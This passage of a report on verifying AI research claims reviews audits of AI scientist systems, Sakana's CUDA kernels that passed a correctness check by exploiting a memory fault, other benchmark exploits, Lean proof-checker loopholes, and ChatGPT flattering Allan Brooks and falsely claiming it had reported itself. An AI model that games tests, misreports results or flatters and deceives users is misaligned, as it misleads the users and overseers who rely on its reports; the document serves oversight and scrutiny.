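Google researchers have developed a similar audit alongside their own research system. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to lead back through recorded steps to its source. Citations must lead to real publications, numbers to logs, method descriptions to code, and conclusions to the claims that support them. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presented the system under its current name in July.

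Science One finds its references in a scholarly database instead of writing them from memory. While drafting a paper, it tags each factual claim with a pointer to a specific log line, score or reference. A separate program compares the claims with those sources before the paper is final. Across 15 papers, the program matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to their log lines, to within 5%.

The audit covers Science One and four other systems. Each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud data centres, and all of them used the same Google model. The auditors made four checks:

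- They re-ran each program and compared its score with the one in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the score varied between runs.
- Five language-model judges read the code for violations of the task's rules, and a majority decided.
- A program looked up every reference in several scholarly databases.
- Language-model judges compared the method section with the code, and counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

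| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking the rules | Nonexistent references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

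The auditors left one of the five problems out of the score check because its score depends on the speed of the hardware.

DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, the two systems with the most fabricated citations, rely on the model's memory for references, while the two systems with none retrieve them from a database. Fabricated citations are therefore among the easiest faults to prevent. But a database match shows only that the cited work exists, so someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

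A paper can also report a nearly correct score for a method that its code doesn't contain. AutoResearchClaw wrote a paper on scheduling database transactions whose reported score was within about 3% of the re-run's, just outside the audit's tolerance. The paper credited the score to a system called "STAR", with a fast way of estimating costs and a compact way of detecting conflicts, but the submitted code had neither. An engineer could run the program successfully and still get a false explanation from the paper of why it worked.

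AI Scientist v2 often reported a score from the wrong experiment. It had tried many versions of its program, and the component that wrote the paper had access to all the results. On one problem, the final program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a different version. Comparing the paper with the final program's log would have revealed the error in a minute.

Google's researchers audited their own system's competitors against a standard they had designed that system to meet. They also had to adapt the competitors to the five problems, and changed 16 to 19 source files in some of them. They attribute most of AI Scientist v2's rule-breaking to a poor fit between that system and the benchmark, and advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or method descriptions. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because they needed helper files that the re-run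 didn't include.

The count of zero for rule-breaking in Science One's row is also too low. One of the problems was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse earlier computation. The official scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in their proper columns. Programs from three systems, including Science One, exploited this by moving values between columns. A majority of the judges caught it only in AI-Researcher's code. Meng and colleagues disclose in a footnote that Science One's code also contained the exploit, but they did not count it because only one judge in five had noticed. If they had, AutoResearchClaw would have the better record on this check.

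The July announcement is less careful. In it, Meng and Pfister write that the competing systems often described sophisticated algorithms, "like 'hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers'", when their code was a simple heuristic. But in the research paper, that phrase comes from Science One's own paper whose description didn't match its code.

The other systems' failures are still real. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks flagged, and anyone can look up the nonexistent references. The ranking is weaker evidence than the individual failures, but an independent group could test it because all four competing systems are open source. FabScore doesn't provide that test because it did not assess Science One, and one of Google's researchers, Jiefeng Chen, worked on both projects.

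### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which language models write kernels, test them and improve the fastest ones. A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, and CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, but few engineers can write them well.

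They tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 operations, against PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 operations, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few operations. The company advertised speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" in its announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025).

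Sakana had also published more than 17,000 of the kernels, so outsiders could examine them. Within four days, Import AI reported that a Twitter user had looked at some and found that the system had avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in the evaluation code.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this kind. The evaluation program first runs the PyTorch version, which writes the right answer into the chip's memory. The generated kernel then does nothing, so it finishes very quickly. If the evaluation program reads the kernel's output from that same stretch of memory, it finds the answer PyTorch left there and marks the kernel correct.

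Sakana confirmed the fault and apologised, in a statement that *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces. It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, give two examples in the revised work:

- One kernel ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. The task's last steps included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list had only one number, so its share was always 1, and the kernel could use that value without calculating it.
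- Another kernel ran 51 times faster at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row by one number. The PyTorch version in the benchmark did the multiplication inefficiently, so the kernel was fast mainly by comparison.

Both kernels can mislead even when their answers are correct. The first provides no evidence about tasks whose answer varies, and the second was compared with slow PyTorch code that an engineer could have fixed without a new kernel. An overseer should therefore examine the task and the comparison program as well as the generated code.

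When Lange and colleagues ran their improved system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks, the average speed-up was 3.13 times. After they removed the flawed tasks, it fell to 1.49 times. A few very large gains can raise an average, so the overseer should also ask for the median and inspect the largest gains one by one.

Sakana AI replaced both the claim and the benchmark. The new benchmark uses several inputs and starting conditions for each task, times the kernels in more than one way, and includes operations from working neural networks. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on this benchmark. The company's announcement page now shows the revised paper's abstract.

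Such faults are common in tests of AI agents. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that frontier models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%).

### A speed-up that the hardware rules out

Very large gains are rare in mature software, while measurement faults are common. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 really is 50 times faster, and 2% have a fault that makes them look that fast. Out of 1,000 kernels, about 21 will appear to be 50 times faster, but only one will be. The overseer should therefore check the measurement before trying to understand the invention.

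Hardware limits often settle the matter with a short calculation. A chip can't process data faster than it can move the data in and out of memory. Nvidia's H100 moves at most about 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose a kernel doubles each of a billion numbers, with four bytes per number. It has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes, so it needs at least

8 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 2.4 milliseconds.

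If a program has to move 8 gigabytes of data and the chip needs at least 2.4 milliseconds to do that, a program that now takes 3 milliseconds can be sped up by at most 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 times. If an AI system reports a speed-up of 30 times, its version would have to finish in 0.1 milliseconds. That would mean moving 80,000 gigabytes per second, about 24 times what the chip can do. Either the new version isn't processing all the data or the timer is wrong. For example, the timer may have stopped before the chip finished, because a graphics chip runs separately from the processor that starts the job.

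The limit must be based on what the task requires, not on what the old program did. Suppose the task has three such steps in a row, and the old program writes its intermediate results to memory between steps. It moves 24 gigabytes and needs at least 7.2 milliseconds. A kernel that does all three steps in one pass moves only 8 gigabytes, so a threefold speedup could be real.

Some tasks are limited by arithmetic rather than by memory. Stanford's lab works through an example that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format. On an H100, moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes at least 0.138, so any total time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. The overseer should calculate both limits and use the longer one. This check can only expose false claims, because a kernel whose reported time is above both limits may still be wrong.

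### Two hundred analyses

Every number in a paper can be correct, with honest code and a perfect re-run, and the finding can still be false because the system tried many analyses and reported the best. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If a system runs 200 analyses on data that contain no real effect, it should expect

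200 × 0.05 = 10

false findings on average. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

An AI agent can run 200 analyses without anyone deciding to run that many. Suppose it has a medical dataset with five possible outcomes and five groups of patients, and it tries four ways of adjusting for age and two rules for discarding odd values. That makes 5 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 200 analyses, which a program can finish in minutes. If there are no real effects and the significance threshold is 5%, an average of ten analyses will give false findings. Because the analyses overlap, these false findings tend to come in clusters, which can be especially persuasive because several analyses seem to confirm each other.

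The problem remains even when some of the effects are real. If 10 of the 200 analyses concern real effects and the test detects 80% of them, the system will report about 8 true findings and 9.5 false ones, and readers can't tell from the reported results which are which.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of analyses. With 200 analyses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00025, and the expected number of false findings falls to 0.05, but many real effects will also fail this stricter test. It is often better to test the selected findings once on fresh data, as researchers do with hits from a drug screen, because few false findings pass twice and a real effect still has a good chance of passing.

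The overseer needs to know everything the system tried, so the claimant should hand over the complete log of analyses, including those that found nothing. A paper with one significant result looks the same whether the system ran one analysis or 200. If that result is a false positive, re-running only the published analysis will reproduce it.

### How physicists propose to validate discoveries

Particle physicists faced this problem long before language models. A new particle may appear only as a small excess of events over the expected background, and chance also produces excesses. If physicists search 1,000 separate energy ranges for an excess that chance would produce in one range out of 740, they should expect to find about 1.4 such excesses even if there is no new particle. This look-elsewhere effect is one reason they usually don't announce a discovery unless chance would produce an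 excess that large only about once in 3.5 million tries.

*VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of articles of the same name that aims to set statistical standards for machine learning in physics. The series' article on discovery, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), begins with what a model is used for, because the same error can be harmless in one use and disastrous in another. If a model that selects interesting collisions finds 60% of them instead of 80%, physicists need more data, but their conclusion remains valid as long as they account for the lower rate. But if a model underestimates the background, ordinary events will look like a discovery.

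Grosso and colleagues say physicists should treat anything an AI system finds while exploring data as a suggestion, then test it on data not used in the search or correct for the number of places the system looked. They apply the same principle to agents that write and adjust their own analysis code, which should work only on simulated data until the analysis is final. Physicists should then run the final analysis on the real measurements. This extends the existing practice of *blind analysis*, which prevents people from adjusting their methods until they like the answer. Running the finished code on real data can also expose bugs.

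Simulations are never perfect, so physicists must correct a model's known errors using independent real data and include the remaining uncertainty in the final result. A model may also have learned a quirk of the simulation that doesn't exist in nature. If it flags an excess, the physicists should be able to explain which events are unusual and how. An excess in only one part of the detector may point to faulty equipment, whereas a consistent pattern across several parts is more promising. Before claiming a discovery, they should have the result independently validated and show that it doesn't depend on one choice of method.

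The article reports no trial of how many false discoveries these recommendations would prevent. Even so, the arithmetic of the 200 analyses is a good reason to adopt the rule on separate data, and the rule also works outside physics. A company that gives an AI agent its sales or patient records can hold back a random half, have the agent commit to one finding, and then test that finding on the hidden half. The hidden half gives a clean test only once, because if the agent sees the result and tries again, the company again has to count how many analyses were run.

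Particle physics has better simulations than most fields, but Grosso and colleagues accept that even there, nobody can fully validate a method for conditions not yet observed. They also warn that checking an agent's analysis can take as much work as writing one. They contrast this with mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean can definitively check a proof. Physicists have no equivalent program for data analysis, and often learn only afterwards whether an analysis was right.

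## Checking mathematical proofs and algorithms

A mathematical claim doesn't depend on a sample, an instrument or a dataset, so an overseer can often settle it completely, though the work required varies widely. Algebra software can check a counterexample in seconds, while a written proof may occupy several experts for months. A program can check a formal proof in hours, but somebody must first make sure that the formal statement matches the original claim.

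### A counterexample anyone can recompute

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. His whole message was about as long as the headline of the Monash Lens article *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) is a polynomial map, and (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches or flips space near a point. Where it isn't zero, the map can be undone within a small neighbourhood. The conjecture, as Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is that if the determinant is the same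 non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

Alpöge's map takes three numbers to three numbers. One way to write it, with *t* = 1 + *xy*, is

*u* = *t*³*z* + *y*²*t*(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*xt*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Two calculations show that it refutes the conjecture:

1. *The determinant is constant.* Differentiate each formula with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*, and combine the nine results into the determinant. Every term containing a variable cancels, which leaves −2.
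2. *Different inputs give the same output.* The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo this, because it would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three places at once.

The second calculation takes a few minutes by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, *w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The first is tedious by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that does it. The software has to compute the determinant as a formula, because getting −2 at a few points wouldn't prove that it is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, within about a day of the announcement.

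An overseer who has done these calculations doesn't need to trust Anthropic or know how the model found the map. Asking a chatbot is much less reliable. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude about the conjecture's history a couple of days after the announcement. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open, which was presumably true when its training data ended.

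### A written proof needs readers

Few results can be checked with a single calculation. In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. A disproof has to show that some arrangements keep exceeding the limit as the number of points grows. Measuring the distances in one arrangement can't establish that, so someone has to check the argument. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A month later, a mathematician at OpenAI had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal version.

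Experts take a long time to check a proof and may still miss errors. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 wrong proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians examined it intensively for two months before a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, partly with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

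### How a program checks a proof

For formal verification, someone rewrites the proof in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Most of the recent AI results use Lean. This is a complete Lean theorem:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

It has these parts:

- *The statement* comes before the `:=`. For every natural number *n*, the sum *n* + *n* is even.
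- *The definitions* give the words in the statement their meaning. Mathlib, Lean's main community library, defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some number *r*.
- *The proof* comes after the `:=`. It offers *n* as the value of *r*, and `rfl` means that the two sides are then identical.
- *The kernel* is the small program that decides. It replaces "even" with its definition, puts *n* in place of *r*, and confirms that *n* + *n* matches *n* + *n*. If the proof had offered *n* + 1, Lean would have rejected it.
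- *The axioms* are assumptions that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One of them lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Each theorem in a long proof relies on earlier ones. If the proof checker's kernel works properly, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how hard it is to read. People still have to check the statement, the definitions and the axioms.

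### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. Suppose an AI system announces a Lean proof of it, with this as the formal statement:

```
theorem twin_primes :
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p, p > N → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The arrow in this statement means "if … then", so the statement requires only that for every number *N* there is some *p* such that, *if* *p* is larger than *N*, both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Zero always works, because it is never larger than *N*. The proof takes one line, and the kernel is right to accept it, since the statement as written is true. A hurried reader will take the statement to mean that for every *N* there is a larger *p* with both *p* and *p* + 2 prime. That is the real conjecture, and replacing the arrow with the symbol for "and" would express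 it correctly.

A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false formal statement. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His deliberately faulty version of the theorem covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Anyone could prove this version false and then announce a computer-checked refutation of Fermat.

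A bad definition is harder to notice because the statement that uses it can look correct. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" on natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof passes Lean's usual checks, and Lean prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

An added axiom can make a proof worthless. When van Doorn wrote a Lean statement of a famous theorem about finite groups, he declared an axiom from which any statement follows. This let him leave out the proofs of supporting theorems, as he explains in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019). That was reasonable because he was only stating the theorem, but anyone offering a proof could use the same axiom to fill every gap.

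Lean's developers recommend a series of increasingly strict checks in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, taking the imported files on trust |
| A list of axioms | No gaps or extra assumptions in anything the proof relies on |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel again, so no code slipped in an unchecked theorem |
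| comparator | The proof is of exactly the statement that the overseer wrote |

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows why Lean's check marks aren't enough. Its very short "proof" got the marks by exploiting a text function that gave one answer by its mathematical definition and another when run as compiled code. The two answers contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof's list of axioms revealed the trick, because it had a fourth entry that amounted to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the function within days.

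Lean's guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive. That is reasonable because a model trained to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit the checker, as Sakana's system exploited its benchmark. The guide reserves comparator for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards. A claimed solution to a famous problem is surely high-risk too.

To use comparator, the overseer writes the statement in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms. The program then builds the AI-written proof in a sandbox, rechecks it with the kernel and compares its statement with the overseer's. Rute's trick would fail because the overseer's file would use ordinary addition. The instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms warn against compiling the submitted proof beforehand. Compiling runs the author's code, which could alter the overseer's file.

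None of this helps if the overseer's statement is wrong. Given the faulty twin prime statement, comparator would confirm that the system had proved that faulty statement. A quick precaution is to ask a model for a short proof and a short refutation of the statement. If either works and the problem is supposed to be hard, the translation is probably wrong. The overseer can also try extreme values by hand, and trying zero reveals the errors in both examples above.

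### Faults in the kernel

Lean's proof-checking kernel is itself a program, and people have found ways to make it accept invalid proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. By 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan had reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of his report. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

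Comparator didn't protect against this fault, since it used the same kernel. Users can add a second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote separately in another language. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda also accepted the disproof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda didn't have the same fault, and Kumar had exploited an unrelated one in nanoda.

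More faults emerged in August, some found by OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records one bogus proof that both kernels accepted because they contained the same kind of mistake. The developers believed a third checker, lean4lean, was not affected. Agreement between two kernels is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a proof is valid.

These episodes are a reason to keep the software up to date and use more than one checker, not to return to human readers alone. Once the developers have fixed a fault, anyone can rerun an old proof on the new version, which takes far less work than having nine mathematicians reread a paper. An overseer should be most suspicious of a formal proof that is surprisingly short, or one that uses obscure features of Lean where ordinary mathematics would do.

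### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, Anthropic's agents produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes dozens of agents working mostly on their own. People set some priorities but wrote no Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

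During the run, a platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. When the last piece fell into place, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem "proved". One agent told the team that this was not yet an independent check of the whole. The team then:

1. recompiled every theorem outside the platform, the next morning;
2. built everything as a single project a day later, with settings that would stop the build if the final theorem relied on any gap or on an axiom beyond the standard three;
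3. derived Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from theirs;
4. ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, and both accepted the proof.

Buzzard also examined it. His own computer ran out of memory, so he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. A clean build on a machine of that size takes nearly six hours. Borrowing the claimant's machine isn't ideal, but the code is public, so others can repeat the build on one they rent.

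The agents wrote some false lemmas (intermediate results). One passed a review because the reviewing agent had argued a case without calculating it. Another agent then calculated it and found a counterexample. Such mistakes waste time but can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel rejects any proof of a false lemma. For the same reason, a reader has to understand only the line that states the theorem, so it doesn't matter that almost nobody will read the 13 million lines.

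The intermediate theorems need more care, because many are restricted versions of well-known results, proved only in the cases this argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. The main result is not a discovery, since Wiles had already proved it. Buzzard has funding to do the same job over five years, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the work but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

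### The finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean proof on 26 October. The company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which is 43.1 million lines long.

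The work turned up many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or forgotten conditions, but 34 needed real attention, or roughly one every 440 pages. The worst was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 proof by Walter, which relied on an assertion that fails for the group PSL₂(49). The team and the group theorists Lyons and Solomon repaired the argument by proving a new theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) concludes that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

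Specialists had relied on that proof for 40 years, so publication is weaker evidence than it seems. The repair also shows that a gap in an AI proof is a reason to reject the proof, but not to conclude that the theorem is false.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena, the definitions behind it take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet contain. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

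A proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence that its definitions are not too narrow. If one were, a real simple group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. If the description of one sporadic group accidentally fitted every group, the classification would be trivially true. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that are too broad.

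### OpenAI's results and the Riemann hypothesis

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the calculated speed of a fluid becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on it and that the proof assistant Lean had checked the result. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but there was still a dispute about credit. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of the method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one, and OpenAI denied this. Checking a proof with a proof assistant doesn't show where an idea came from or whether it is new, so it wouldn't have helped with the Erdős announcement of October 2025 either.

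On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the release covers around 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October.

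The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code. That fits the idea that formal checking catches such errors, but over half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so one mistake could easily have affected only papers without it by chance.

Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results came with "a complete Lean certificate proving correctness", but added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. Buzzard later examined the code and found that, of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it covered the main theorems. An overseer who reads "checked in Lean" should therefore ask which numbered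 theorem the code proves.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis is that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have real part 1/2. A formal statement must exclude the function's other zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, or it would be false and could be refuted in a few lines. Mathlib has long contained a short statement of the hypothesis that excludes them, so an overseer can check any formal proof against a statement that mathematicians wrote in advance.

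An earlier result on the same function had both kinds of check. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) reports that a research version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the known minimum share of zeros that obey it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, who both work for Anthropic, examined the argument and how it related to earlier work. Claude and another Anthropic employee produced a Lean version that passed comparator. Comparator can confirm the theorem without relying on the judgment of Anthropic's employees, but only a reader who knows the field can assess how much of the argument is new.

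### Faster on paper

An algorithm needs a proof that its answers are correct and a proof that it finishes within a certain number of steps. Lean can check both, but the second proof depends on what counts as a step.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into frequencies, and phones, scanners and audio software use it. The standard method takes about *n* × log *n* steps for *n* numbers. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (2026) that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that about *n* × √(log *n*) steps are enough and that no method can do better. The proof, which has a machine-checked Lean version, applies to linear circuits, a model of computation that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers.

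For a million numbers, log *n* (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, which might suggest a program more than four times as fast. But the word "about" hides a constant multiplier. Suppose the new method takes *A* × *n* × √(log *n*) steps and the old one *B* × *n* × log *n*. The new method wins only when

√(log *n*) > *A* ÷ *B*.

The theorem holds whatever the constant factors in the running times are, but the ratio of the new method's constant, *A*, to the old method's, *B*, determines how large *n* must be before the new method is faster. If *A* is ten times *B*, log *n* must exceed 100, which means sorting more than 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, numbers. No computer could store that many. If *A* is five times *B*, the new method is faster above about 34 million numbers.

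Even a small constant wouldn't guarantee a faster program, because the circuit model ignores the time a chip spends moving data. Similarly, the lower bound rules out better linear circuits but not better hardware. Someone who wants a faster Fourier transform still has to write the program and time it against the best existing one.

Proofs about software can also leave out things that users care about. kirancodes.me discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem covers only files that the program made itself, so it doesn't cover what happens when somebody gives the program a damaged or hostile file. Testing found an implementation bug in lean-zip, although people had described it as free of them.

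Lean could not fully check the claims made for most inventions. A formal proof that assumes Newton's laws could confirm that Klemz's thruster produces no net force. Another could confirm that a mathematical model of the C₃H film's crystal has a thermal conductivity of 660 watts per metre-kelvin. But no proof could show that the model describes a real film, or that following the recipe will produce the film.

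## How far human and AI reviewers can be relied on

Many claims never get a decisive test. The experiment may be too expensive, or the overseer may have to decide this week about a material that would take a year to make. The overseer then has to rely on a reviewer's opinion, which is useful only if the reviewer treats true and false claims differently. If a reviewer approves 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, their approval barely raises the chance that a claim is true. The only way to measure these rates is to test the reviewer on claims that have already been settled.

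### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The first opinion an overseer hears usually comes from the person who prompted the model, and that person may have spent weeks reading assurances from the model that the claim is true.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how the conversation grew into a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers gain new properties over time. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about three weeks, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). The New York Times reported the case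 that August, and the OECD lists it as an AI incident in *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025).

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check. Early on he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he hadn't finished school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it said it wasn't. He put all these questions to the system whose judgment was in doubt, in a conversation already full of praise for the theory.

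Brooks also asked others for their opinions. Four old friends were enthusiastic, but his brother told him to snap out of it. Google's Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, Brooks would have a mind almost without precedent. This reply was conditional and did not assess the theory. ChatGPT wholeheartedly endorsed it, but Brooks remained uncertain.

On 24 May Brooks opened a new Gemini chat. He had realized that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that the theory was false.

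The neutral question helped, but Gemini's answer was less impressive than it looks. Almost no amateur breaks modern encryption in three weeks, so a chatbot that answered "approaching 0%" to every such story would nearly always be right, but it would also dismiss the rare true one. A cryptographer whom Brooks had contacted sent him puzzles to solve with his method. This was a better test because anyone who can break encryption can read a message a stranger has encrypted, whatever reviewers think of the theory.

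Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's safety tools on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. Milton reports that ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. Near the end, it told him that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. A model's statement that it has "verified" a result deserves no more trust than that claim unless a log records the check.

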